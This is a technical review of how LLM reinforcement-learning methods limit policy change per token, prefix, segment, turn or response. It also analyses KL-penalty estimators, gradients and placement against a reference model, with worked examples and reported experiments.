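DPPO and DRPO apply the same limit at every position and test each position separately. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* argues that this ignores where a change occurs and how much the preceding text has already changed.

A change early in a response can affect everything that follows. In the paper's bound, the possible error from a change at token *t* is proportional to the number of tokens after it, *T* − *t*. In a response of 1,000 tokens, the same change in distribution can therefore cause 99 times as much error at token 10 as at token 990. The bound describes the worst case, and it concerns the reliability of the surrogate rather than the importance of the token. Changing the last digit of an answer may have a large effect on the reward, but the surrogate already accounts for it because little text follows.

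Small changes can also accumulate without any of them reaching the threshold. Qi and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem in which the error is at most

$$4\,\xi\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{TV}}(s_t)\right]$$

This bound grows with the total movement over the response instead of with the square of the response's length. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound falls below 1 only if the expected total movement is below 0.25, which is an average of 0.00025 per token in a response of 1,000 tokens. DPPO's threshold of 0.15 allows 600 times that average at every position.

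If every token in Example 1 starts at a probability of 0.5, DPPO keeps all 1,000 gradients, but the changes of 0.005 per token add up to 5. If the policy changed by similar amounts on other responses, the bound would allow an error of 20.

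## The case for limiting the prefix, a segment or a turn

DPPO applies the same limit to every token, although an early change alters the context for every later token and small changes accumulate. Suppose an update changes the next-token distribution by a total variation distance of 0.001 at every prefix. Even if the old and new policies are sampled so that their tokens match as often as possible, their texts will have diverged with a probability of about 1% after 10 tokens and 63% after 1,000.

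A single ratio for the whole response measures the accumulated change but not the order in which it occurred. Some researchers therefore limit how far the policy has moved over the prefix up to each token. Others divide the response into segments or turns and limit the change in each one.

### Two exact forms of the improvement

The change in expected reward between the rollout policy μ and the updated policy π depends on the ratio for the whole response, *W*:

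$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[R\,(W-1)\bigr],\qquad W=\prod_{t=1}^{T}r_t$$

There are two ways to split *W* − 1 into one term per token. Each multiplies a token's own change, *r<sub>t</sub>* − 1, by the ratios of other tokens:

$$W-1=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-1)\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}r_j=\sum_{t=1}^{T}(r_t-1)\prod_{j=1}^{t-1}r_j$$

The first sum corrects each token's term with the ratios of later tokens, and the second uses the ratios of earlier tokens. For a response of two tokens with ratios of 1.2 and 1.5, *W* is 1.8, so both sums equal 0.8. The terms are 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3 and 0.5 in the first sum, and 0.2 and 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 in the second. The ordinary token objective has no correction and gives 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. The missing 0.1 arises only because both tokens' probabilities changed, and the first sum assigns it to the earlier token while the second assigns it to the later one.

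*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, published by Tencent researchers in June 2026, starts from the first sum. Its method, CPPO (Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization), keeps the token objective and limits the error from dropping the future ratios. The average of |*r<sub>t</sub>* − 1| is twice the total variation distance at token *t*. The average error in the missing future ratio is at most twice the sum of the distances allowed at all later tokens. Multiplying the two gives

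$$|\text{error}|\leq4\,\xi\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}u_t\sum_{j=t+1}^{T}\ell_j$$

Here ξ is the largest possible absolute reward, *u<sub>t</sub>* is the expected distance at token *t*, and ℓ<sub>j</sub> is the limit at token *j*. If the limit is the same at every token, the inner sum is proportional to *T* − *t*, which is why early tokens need stricter limits under this bound.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EPIC*, use the second sum. A token and the text before it do not determine the final reward, so they average over the ways in which the old policy might finish the response. This gives

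$$J(\pi)-J(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t^{\text{pre}}A^{\mu}(s_t,y_t)\right],\qquad r_t^{\text{pre}}=\prod_{k=1}^{t}r_k$$

*A*<sup>μ</sup> is the exact advantage of one token, meaning how much choosing it changes the expected reward if the old policy generates the rest. The prefix ratio *r*<sub>t</sub><sup>pre</sup> corrects for the probability of reaching that point and the probability of choosing the token. Ratios for later tokens are unnecessary because the advantage already averages over possible continuations.

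The two forms describe the same quantity, so they are compatible, but they lead to different budgets because CPPO drops a factor that EPIC keeps. CPPO therefore has an error to control, and that error weighs most on early tokens. EPIC's formula has no such error, so it doesn't determine how the limit should vary with position. Li, Wu and colleagues instead allow the KL divergence of the first *t* tokens to reach *t*δ, an average of δ per token at every length.

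### CPPO's position weight and running budget

CPPO changes only DPPO's mask. It multiplies the measured distance at each token, *D<sub>t</sub>*, by a weight *w<sub>t</sub>* that falls in a straight line from 1 at the first token to 0.8 at the last. It also keeps two running totals over the preceding tokens: the sum of the weighted distances, *S*<sub>t−1</sub>, and the sum of the weights, *W*<sub>t−1</sub>. An update that moves a token's probability further from its old value keeps its gradient only if

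$$w_tD_t\leq\min\bigl(\delta,\ \delta+\delta_b W_{t-1}-S_{t-1}\bigr)$$

The first limit, δ, applies to the token alone. The second limit shrinks when the weighted average distance over the prefix exceeds δ<sub>b</sub>. As in DPPO, updates that move a probability back towards its old value always keep their gradient.

The following example has five tokens, with δ = 0.15 and δ<sub>b</sub> = 0.02. Token 4 is moving back towards its old probability and the others are moving away.

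| Token | Weight | Distance | Weighted distance | Limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.150 | keeps |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 | 0.070 | keeps |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.081 | 0.070 | removes |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.06 | 0.051 | 0.007 | keeps (moving back) |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.008 | −0.027 | removes |

At token 3, the running totals are *S* = 0.119 and *W* = 1.95, so the limit is 0.15 + 0.02 × 1.95 − 0.119 = 0.070. DPPO with a threshold of 0.15 would keep all five gradients. CPPO removes the gradient of token 5, even though that token's distribution has barely changed, because the earlier tokens have used up the budget. Tokens 3 and 4 count towards the total whether or not they keep their gradients, since the later text still depends on them. If the first four tokens' distributions had not changed, token 5's could have changed by 0.15 / 0.8 = 0.1875.

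The running budget also catches changes that an average over the whole response would miss. If the first 100 tokens of a 1,000-token response each change by 0.1 and the rest do not, the average change is only 0.01, but CPPO would start removing gradients at the second token.

The theory supports decreasing the weights over the response more than it supports CPPO's specific values. For a response of 1,000 tokens and rewards of at most 1, a uniform limit of 0.15 gives an error bound of about 45,000. CPPO's theorem lowers it to about 7,500 with the settings above, which is still useless as a guarantee. The bound is tightest when the weights are proportional to the number of remaining tokens and so approach zero at the end, but CPPO's weights fall by only a fifth.

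The budget is also looser in practice than a fixed δ<sub>b</sub> suggests. In models with no training after pretraining, the distances were very large at first, and a fixed budget would have removed too many early updates. For these models, the researchers set δ<sub>b</sub> to the 90th percentile of the distances in each response, but kept it between 0.02 and 0.04. A response with larger distances can therefore receive up to twice the budget of one with smaller distances.

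CPPO scored higher than DPPO on all four models tested, with the same distance estimate and the same δ. The ablations, most of them on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, examine where the gain came from:

- Adding either the position weights or the running budget to DPPO improved accuracy, and using both improved it most.
- Shuffling the position weights within each response lowered accuracy. The shuffled version had the same set of limits but assigned them to random positions.
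- Replacing the mask with a gradual reduction of the gradient made little difference. Switching from total variation to KL divergence, or from the 20 most probable tokens to the binary approximation, also made little difference.
- Applying a maximum and an average KL limit to whole responses, as Trust Region Masking does, performed about as well as DPPO. Using the same two numbers in CPPO's rule performed better.

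The shuffling test is the most informative because it separates the effect of the limits' order from the effect of their variety. Its result is surprising, since the limits range only from 0.15 to 0.1875. The paper shows this result as a training curve without scores, and it would take repeated runs to establish that such a small difference in limits matters. The comparison with Trust Region Masking is harder to interpret, because that method removes whole responses regardless of the update's direction.

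CPPO's lead over DPPO grew during training, which the researchers attribute to the running budget tightening as changes accumulate. But their measurements show that the budget did most of its masking early in training. Early masking could have lasting benefits, though the ablations do not test this.

### EPIC's limit on the prefix ratio

EPIC measures how far each prefix has moved by passing its ratio through the function

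$$\phi(r)=r-1-\log r$$

The KL divergence between the old and new distributions over prefixes is the average of −log *r* under the old policy. For a single prefix, −log *r* can be negative, so it cannot serve as a distance. Adding *r* − 1 makes every value at least zero, and it leaves the KL divergence unchanged because *r* − 1 averages to zero under the old policy. The resulting value is 0 for a prefix with a ratio of 1, 0.31 for one that has become twice as probable, and 0.19 for one that has become half as probable.

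For ratios near 1, φ(*r*) is close to (*r* − 1)²/2, and a limit on φ works much like PPO's ordinary clip. In the EPIC runs, prefix ratios were too far from 1 for quadratic approximations like this one to be accurate. The average size of the log-ratio was about 0.7 at a typical training step. At that size, half the squared log-ratio would underestimate φ by 22% for prefixes that have become more probable and overestimate it by 25% for those that have become less probable.

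EPIC's limit for the first *t* tokens is

$$\phi\bigl(r_t^{\text{pre}}\bigr)\leq\frac{t\,\delta}{\bar p_t}$$

where *p̄<sub>t</sub>* is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the old policy gave to those tokens. The setting for δ is 0.0005 for prefixes that have become less probable and 0.002 for those that have become more probable. With a *p̄* of 0.8, the permitted ranges are:

| Prefix length | Range for the prefix ratio | Range for its geometric mean |
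|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.965 to 1.07 | 0.965 to 1.07 |
| 100 tokens | 0.69 to 1.88 | 0.996 to 1.006 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.25 to 5.1 | 0.9986 to 1.0016 |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.0007 to 29 | 0.9993 to 1.0003 |

The budget grows with length, but the permitted change per token shrinks. While the ratio is near 1, the limit on its logarithm grows with the square root of *t*. Independent random fluctuations in the token ratios accumulate at the same rate, whereas consistent changes in one direction accumulate in proportion to *t*. EPIC therefore allows random fluctuations but limits consistent changes.

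Dividing by *p̄<sub>t</sub>* is a heuristic. A prefix contributes to the KL divergence in proportion to its probability, so Li, Wu and colleagues wanted a looser limit for improbable prefixes. The actual probability of a long prefix is far too small to use as the divisor. For 100 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, it is about 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup>, and dividing by it would remove the limit. When they tried using the actual probability, almost all the clipping occurred near the start of the response, and final accuracy on AIME 2024 was about 27%, compared with 33% for the geometric mean. The test has 30 problems with eight answers each, so the difference is about 15 correct answers.

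#### What the KL limit does

TRPO subtracts a KL penalty to cover the possible error in its surrogate. EPIC's formula for the improvement is exact, so it needs no such penalty. Li, Wu and colleagues prove that the true improvement is at least their objective minus λ times a KL divergence, for any λ of zero or more. The proof only uses the fact that subtracting a non-negative number from the true improvement cannot make it larger, so the result is equally valid when λ is zero. As Li, Wu and colleagues acknowledge, the KL term regularises the update by discouraging large steps, but the improvement formula is valid without it.

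There is still a reason to limit the step, because an exact formula can be impossible to estimate from a few samples. The variance of the prefix ratio, like that of the whole-response ratio, can grow exponentially with length. EPIC therefore trains on a modified objective that weights each token by the geometric mean of the token ratios in the prefix, replaces the unknown token advantage with GRPO's shared advantage for the response, and passes the gradient only through the current token. This objective is no longer exact. In the same ablation, weighting tokens by their full product instead gave about 31%, only about five fewer correct answers than the geometric mean.

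Clipping also does not guarantee that the KL divergence stays within *t*δ. Li, Wu and colleagues give a simple example in which two tokens start with equal probability, one with an advantage of 1 and the other with −1. If the update moves their probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, the KL divergence is already 1.6. A ratio clip then removes both gradients, since each token has moved in the intended direction, so the clipped objective does not move the policy back.

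EPIC scored higher than GRPO and GSPO in its main experiment. It also beat CTPO, an earlier method that clips a cumulative prefix ratio with different limits for each position. Since both EPIC and CTPO use the prefix, this suggests that how the limits are set matters as well as the unit they apply to.

#### CPPO and EPIC on the three examples

The following table applies both methods to the 1,000-token examples, with CPPO's δ set to 0.15. It assumes that every token in Example 1 started at a probability of 0.5, and that in Examples 2 and 3 only token 500 changed and the other tokens have a probability of 0.8.

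| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPO | keeps all | keeps all | removes token 500 |
| EPIC | keeps tokens 1 to 64 | keeps tokens 1 to 499 | keeps all |

In Example 1, where every ratio is 1.01, EPIC keeps the gradients until the accumulated change exceeds the budget at token 65. CPPO keeps all 1,000 gradients because each distribution has moved by only 0.005, well below the average that its running budget allows. So CPPO, which was designed to control accumulated change, does not limit it in this example.

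In Example 2, EPIC removes the rare token and everything after it, because every later prefix contains that token. Position also affects Example 3. If the fall from 0.99 to 0.80 happened at the first token instead, EPIC would remove roughly the first 34 gradients, until the growing budget caught up with the change, and keep the rest.

### Segments based on uncertainty

Unlike segment methods, a prefix limit doesn't require deciding where one step of reasoning ends and the next begins. Mathematical reasoning has no reliable markers for these boundaries, so two segment methods use entropy to place them.

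*HISPO* (Lai-Dang and Shin, 2026) splits each response into segments at peaks in the entropy of the next-token distribution. It computes the entropy at each position during generation, smooths the values, and ends a segment at each peak among the top 40%, keeping the peaks at least 64 tokens apart. For each segment, it takes the geometric mean of the token ratios and clips it, much as GSPO does for a whole response. The method assumes that high uncertainty marks a boundary between one stretch of reasoning and the next.

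HISPO also redistributes credit among segments according to their average entropy, with hardly any regard to length. If two segments have the same average entropy but one has 100 tokens and the other 900, each token in the shorter one counts nine times as much. Any gain could come from this weighting instead of from the unit of clipping.

The evidence is weak. Lai-Dang and Shin trained one model with 1.7 billion parameters, using a very small set of adapter weights (rank-1 LoRA), with one run per method. They chose each method's best checkpoint on the same six benchmarks used for the final comparison. HISPO initially had the highest rate of solving a problem at least once in eight attempts on all six. When they generated new answers from the HISPO and GSPO checkpoints, average accuracy was 28.0% and 27.8%, respectively, with a 95% interval for the difference of −1.5 to 2.0 percentage points.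 Results also depended on the minimum spacing between peaks. In a separate test on three benchmarks, HISPO averaged 43.6% with a spacing of 64 tokens but 41.2% with 128, below GRPO's 42.1%. Lai-Dang and Shin did not compare entropy boundaries with fixed or random ones, so it is unknown whether the boundaries mark anything useful.

*ESPO* (Sheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups tokens by entropy, regardless of their position in the response. One group might contain the most uncertain 20% of tokens. Each group has its own geometric mean ratio and a clipping range proportional to its average entropy. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a group with an average entropy of 1 nat has a range of about 0.998 to 1.002. The method assumes that tokens with similar uncertainty need similar limits. It does not try to identify where a decision begins or ends, and a group's ratio does not measure the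 change in the probability of any continuous passage.

ESPO's ablation is more substantial. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks was 42.5% with the full method and 32.4% without the grouping. Replacing the entropy-based ranges with either GSPO's narrow range or DAPO's wide one gave about 35%. However, CISPO reached 41.1% on the same model, and ESPO led it by just 0.1 points on the models with 4 and 14 billion parameters. The grouping seems to matter within ESPO, but CISPO, a simpler token-level method, performed almost as well without it.

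### Combining token and response limits

Some methods avoid choosing a boundary by using both ends of the scale. DHPO, the method in *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences*, averages the token's ratio with GSPO's ratio for the response:

$$m_t=w_t\,r_t+(1-w_t)\,\bar r$$

The weight *w<sub>t</sub>* is either 0.5 or a value that rises with the entropy at that token. DHPO clips each ratio to the range 0.8 to 1.28 before combining them. As in GSPO, a range this wide puts almost no limit on the response ratio.

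Suppose a token in a successful response has a ratio of 1.5 and the whole response has a ratio of 1.001. PPO would remove the token's gradient. With equal weights, DHPO removes only the half that comes from the token ratio. In practice, DHPO therefore behaves like a softer token clip and is only weak evidence for limiting whole responses.

DHPO had a higher average score than GRPO and GSPO on all three Qwen3 models tested. Entropy-based weights did better than equal weights on two of them and worse on the third. A single clip on the combined ratio gave similar accuracy but larger fluctuations during training, so separate limits seem to affect the smoothness of training more than the final accuracy.

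GMPO (Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization) combines the units differently. Glazyrina and colleagues, whose soft-weighted method builds on it, give its objective for one response as

$$A\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\text{clip}(r_t)\right)^{1/T}$$

GMPO clips each token's ratio before averaging, on the side determined by the sign of the advantage. A token outside the range loses its gradient, while the rest of the response keeps a shared weight. If one token in a successful response of 1,000 has a ratio of 50 and the others have not changed, GSPO's ratio is 1.0039, and its usual range would remove the whole response from the update. With an upper token limit of 1.28, GMPO removes only that token and gives the others a weight of 1.0002. It treats an extreme token as an outlier that should not determine whether the other tokens contribute to the update.

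Tests disagree on how GMPO compares with other methods. In the DHPO experiments on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, GMPO was the best existing method, with an average of 58.7%, and CISPO was the worst, at 52.4%. In the ESPO experiments on the same model, CISPO was the best existing method and GMPO was the worst, at 32.7%. The averages cover different benchmarks, so only the rankings are comparable. The two research teams overlap, and they used the same training questions. The main differences in training were the maximum response length, which was 4,096 tokens for DHPO and 16,384 for ESPO, and the batch and group sizes. Because the ranking reversed between these setups, it is a poor basis for preferring one unit over another.

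### Turns and marked spans

The boundaries are clearer when an agent works with tools, because it writes a message, the environment replies, and it writes again. A turn-level method treats each message as one decision. It computes one ratio from the message's tokens and leaves out the environment's replies, which the model did not generate. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* provides the theoretical case, a stronger guarantee for turns.

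A turn can still contain very different kinds of text. Suppose an agent reasons for 5,000 tokens and then issues a 10-token command. If an update doubles the probability of each command token and leaves the probabilities of the reasoning tokens unchanged, the command becomes about 1,000 times as probable, but the geometric mean ratio for the turn is only 1.0014. Averaging over the turn would hide most of the change in the command, which is the part that acts on the environment.

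In *Thinkquel*, Li, Attar and Dong (2025) divide each response at a boundary set by the output format. Their model answers questions about databases by writing a short plan and then a query in dbt, a tool built on the database language SQL. The plan has a separate ratio for each token, because its rewards depend on details such as naming the right tables and columns. The query has one length-normalised ratio, because it either returns the right result or fails as a whole. Each part also has its own reward and advantage, so a bad plan does not directly lower the probability of the query's tokens.

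This unit matches the reward well, but it requires a task with a fixed format and a way to score each part. Li, Attar and Dong report faster and steadier training than with GRPO or GSPO on a 14-billion-parameter model. On a 32-billion-parameter model, their method returned the exact result for 61.8% of 500 test questions, which is 18 questions (3.6 percentage points) more than GSPO. Since the method changes both the ratios and the assignment of rewards, the comparison cannot show which change helped.

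## The case for a penalty on distance from a fixed reference model

Limits on policy change per token, prefix, turn or response reset with each new rollout policy, so small changes can still add up over a run. A penalty on distance from a fixed reference policy keeps growing as the model moves away from that reference.

### The objective and its optimum

For one prompt, the objective is the expected reward minus a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the reference policy:

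$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The second form moves the reward inside the logarithm. Its denominators do not add up to 1, but dividing them by their sum *Z* turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta},\qquad J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

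*Z* does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training models after pretraining, Lambert calls π\* the reward-tilted reference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents the same result as the solution of a control problem with a KL penalty.

Suppose a model has three possible responses to a question. A is wrong, B is correct, and C is an unusual response that the scoring rule happens to rate above B. The last three columns show the optimal probabilities for different values of β:

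| Response | Reward | Reference | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.70 | 0.457 | 0.230 | 0.00002 |
| B | 1 | 0.29 | 0.514 | 0.704 | 0.163 |
| C | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.066 | 0.837 |

With β = 0.5, the unnormalised values are 0.70, 0.29 × *e*² = 2.14 and 0.01 × *e*³ = 0.20. Dividing each by their sum, 3.04, gives the probabilities. C becomes more probable than B only when β falls below about 0.15. If B and C had the same reward, B would be 29 times as probable as C at every β.

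### The same penalty for responses and tokens

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Averaging each term over the possible next tokens at its prefix gives the KL divergence there, which proves the chain rule:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}\right]=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\bigr)\right]$$

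A penalty on the whole response therefore has the same value as a penalty on every token. The choice of unit affects only how developers estimate the penalty and its gradient and how they weight the tokens, whereas with clipping it determines which updates are removed.

The penalty is a sum over tokens, so it is larger for longer responses. At a β of 0.001, an average divergence of 0.1 nats per token reduces the reward by 0.1 over 1,000 tokens and by 1 over 10,000.

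The gradients can differ even though the values agree. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, write the gradient of the response-level penalty as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t)\sum_{j=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(y_j\mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid s_j)}\right]$$

The inner sum runs over the current token and all later ones, because each token affects which prefixes the model reaches. A loss that treats each token separately keeps only the term for *j* = *t*.

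For example, suppose the first token of a response is "so" or "thus", and both policies give each word a probability of 0.5. The policies agree on the next token after "so" but diverge by 2 nats after "thus". The divergence over the response is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1. The response-level gradient makes "thus" less probable, since that avoids the prefix where the policies disagree. The token-level loss has no gradient at the first token and acts only on the second.

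Tang and Munos measured the difference by training a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate one with 70 billion, using only the KL divergence. The response-level gradient reduced the divergence faster than the best token-level loss. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses reduced the gradient's variance and helped further, as did dropping the terms for earlier tokens, which average to zero.

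PPO can include the later terms by subtracting each token's log-ratio from its reward, so that a token's return includes the penalties on the tokens that follow it. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the value of each possible next token under the penalised objective. The paper shows that this method is equivalent, in a specific sense, to a version of PPO. On summarisation and single-turn dialogue, the method optimised the objective about as well as PPO, but a language model judge preferred its responses more often.

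### Estimators and where to put them

An exact KL divergence at a prefix needs the probabilities of the whole vocabulary, so most training software estimates it from the sampled token. Let *h* be the token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current policy. The common estimators are

$$k_1=-\log h,\qquad k_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(\log h)^2,\qquad k_3=h-1-\log h$$

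The log-ratio *k*<sub>1</sub> is correct on average, but it is noisy and can be negative. The squared log-ratio *k*<sub>2</sub> is less noisy but biased. *k*<sub>3</sub>, which has the same form as EPIC's measure of how far a prefix has moved, adds *h* − 1 to *k*<sub>1</sub>. This term averages zero, so *k*<sub>3</sub> is also correct on average. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes GRPO's use of *k*<sub>3</sub> to its lower variance and non-negativity.

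A good estimate of the divergence can still have the wrong gradient, because the policy affects the divergence both through the ratio at each token and through how often it generates that token. If developers add the estimate to the loss, the software differentiates the ratio but ignores the sampling. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts for the sampling, because the estimate then becomes a fixed number that multiplies the gradient of the log-probability.

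The table shows that multiplier for a single token. The penalty lowers the token's probability when the multiplier is positive and raises it when the multiplier is negative.

| Token's probability relative to the reference | *k*<sub>1</sub> in reward or *k*<sub>2</sub> in loss | *k*<sub>3</sub> in loss | *k*<sub>3</sub> in reward | *k*<sub>1</sub> in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 | 3.62 | 1 |
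| Twice | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Half | −0.69 | −1 | 0.31 | 1 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 | 94.4 | 1 |

The first column of multipliers gives the gradient of the intended penalty. With *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss, the reference disappears from the gradient because it is a constant. Every token then gets the same multiplier, and the resulting gradients average to zero, leaving only noise. With *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward, the penalty is positive whether a token's probability has risen or fallen relative to the reference, so it further lowers probabilities that are already much too low.

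GRPO puts *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss. Tang and Munos show that all of its pull toward the reference comes from the *h* − 1 term, which was only meant to reduce noise. On average, the gradient at each prefix is that of the reversed divergence, D<sub>KL</sub>(π<sub>ref</sub> ‖ π). This also reaches zero when the policies match, but it leads to a different compromise with the reward:

$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-R(y)}$$

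where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, the optimum becomes 0.23 for A, 0.28 for B and 0.48 for C. The intended penalty would give C only 0.07. The reversed divergence weights each response by its reference probability, so it barely registers a large rise in a response that the reference rarely generates. In a test with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos confirmed that training with this loss converged to the reversed optimum.

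#### The unit matters again

*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward and *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss have the same expected gradient when the model trains on fresh data. The proof treats the whole response as one action. Computing *k*<sub>2</sub> for each token and summing gives only the partial gradient that Tang and Munos describe.

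The two versions can differ greatly on a single response. In Example 1, all 1,000 tokens have a ratio of 1.01. If the rollout policy is also the reference, the response-level version multiplies each token's gradient by the total log-ratio, 9.95, while the token-level version multiplies it by 0.00995. Much of this difference is noise that cancels over many responses, but the response-level version also accounts for each token's effect on later tokens.

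Using *k*<sub>3</sub> at the response level is dangerous because *h* becomes a product over the tokens. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less probable than under the reference, the multiplier is about −23,000, compared with −10 for *k*<sub>2</sub>. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which trains models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, reports that *k*<sub>3</sub> made response-level training unstable and uses *k*<sub>2</sub> instead.

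Other researchers keep *k*<sub>3</sub> for monitoring but change the gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of *k*<sub>3</sub> with the gradient of *k*<sub>2</sub>, and *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) derives corrected losses for both directions of the divergence.

#### Experiments on placement

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with fresh data and values of β from 0.05 to 1. Training collapsed partially or completely at every value of β with *k*<sub>3</sub> in the reward, and was unstable at several values with *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss. It was stable with either *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward or *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss.

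Of those two, *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward gave higher accuracy. At a β of 0.05, its average relative advantage on Qwen was 6% in mathematics and 19% in college physics, chemistry and biology, which the training did not cover. On Llama, the advantage was larger in mathematics, at 16%, than in the sciences, at 4%.

The advantage may not come entirely from the correct direction of the divergence. The same β can restrain the policy by different amounts in the two versions, and *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward also includes each token's effect on later tokens. Tang and Munos compared the training reward that Llama 3 8B reached at each distance from the reference, which partly avoids the problem of unequal restraint. With a β of 0.001, the correct gradient and *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss gave similar results, and Tang and Munos suggest that the direction matters little while the policies remain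 close. In the imitation experiment, where the models started far apart, *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss made little progress.

In a smaller experiment on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that using *k*<sub>1</sub> in the loss was almost indistinguishable from using no penalty. Using *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss kept the model closer to the reference than using *k*<sub>3</sub> did, and the rewards varied less.

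Where the penalty is applied also changes the effective strength of β. GRPO's division by the standard deviation rescales the rewards but not a penalty in the loss. In the earlier example with 4 correct responses out of 16, this makes the rewards 2.3 times larger relative to the penalty. In PPO-style training, developers subtract the penalty from the reward first and then normalise the result, so both are scaled by the same factor.

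### DeepSeek's correction for old data

All these gradients assume that the current policy generated the data. If a different policy generated it, they need a correction for the difference between the two policies. When the penalty is in the reward, PPO's probability ratio provides this correction, and PPO's clip applies to the penalty too. Liu and colleagues point out that implementations with the penalty in the loss usually omit the correction. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* derives the weight that each form of the penalty needs.

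*DeepSeek-V3.2* multiplies *k*<sub>3</sub> by the token's probability ratio:

$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\,\bigl(h-1-\log h\bigr)$$

Averaged over tokens from the rollout policy μ, this equals the exact KL divergence at the prefix. The current policy π now appears explicitly in the weight, so the software also differentiates the part of the divergence that depends on sampling. The multiplier on the token's gradient becomes

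$$\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid s_t)}\,\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

The correction helps even on fresh data, where the ratio is 1. If the model gives a token a hundredth of the probability that the reference model does, the correction changes the token's multiplier from −99 to −4.61. DeepSeek's researchers wanted to remove the uncorrected penalty's unbounded weights, which they say produce noisy updates that accumulate and degrade the model's responses.

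DeepSeek calls the estimate unbiased, which is true at each prefix in the batch. But the prefixes still come from the old policy, and the loss omits a token's effect on later divergences. Shah and colleagues explain that an exact response-level correction would need the ratio for the whole response, which has very high variance.

A KL penalty can stabilise training on data from older versions of the policy even when its gradient is biased. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on arithmetic puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with a β of 0.005. Using *k*<sub>1</sub> in the reward or *k*<sub>3</sub> in the loss gives a biased gradient in this setting, but both stabilised runs that were unstable without a penalty.

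### Penalising only some tokens

The response-level divergence gives every token's term a weight of 1, but developers can choose other weights. *Token-Level Policy Optimization* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a mask to apply a KL constraint only to tokens that have a positive advantage and falling entropy. At these tokens, training reinforces a choice while the alternatives lose probability. Exempting the rest leaves the model free to lower the probability of bad tokens or to become less certain.

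Lin and colleagues report that their method converged in half the time GRPO and DAPO needed. The method also changes how it assigns a response's reward to individual tokens, so the mask may account for only part of the speedup.

A selective penalty loses the guarantee of the full one because its sum is no longer the KL divergence between the two policies' distributions over responses, so the formula for π\* doesn't apply. The policy can move any distance from the reference model at the exempt tokens without penalty, and those tokens also determine which prefixes come next.

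### Moving the reference

A fixed reference can hold back a long run after the model has learned something useful. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL, a recipe for prolonged training that periodically replaces the reference with the current model and uses *k*<sub>2</sub> in the loss. They see ProRL as evidence that the penalty can stabilise long runs without the drop in performance that led other developers to remove it.

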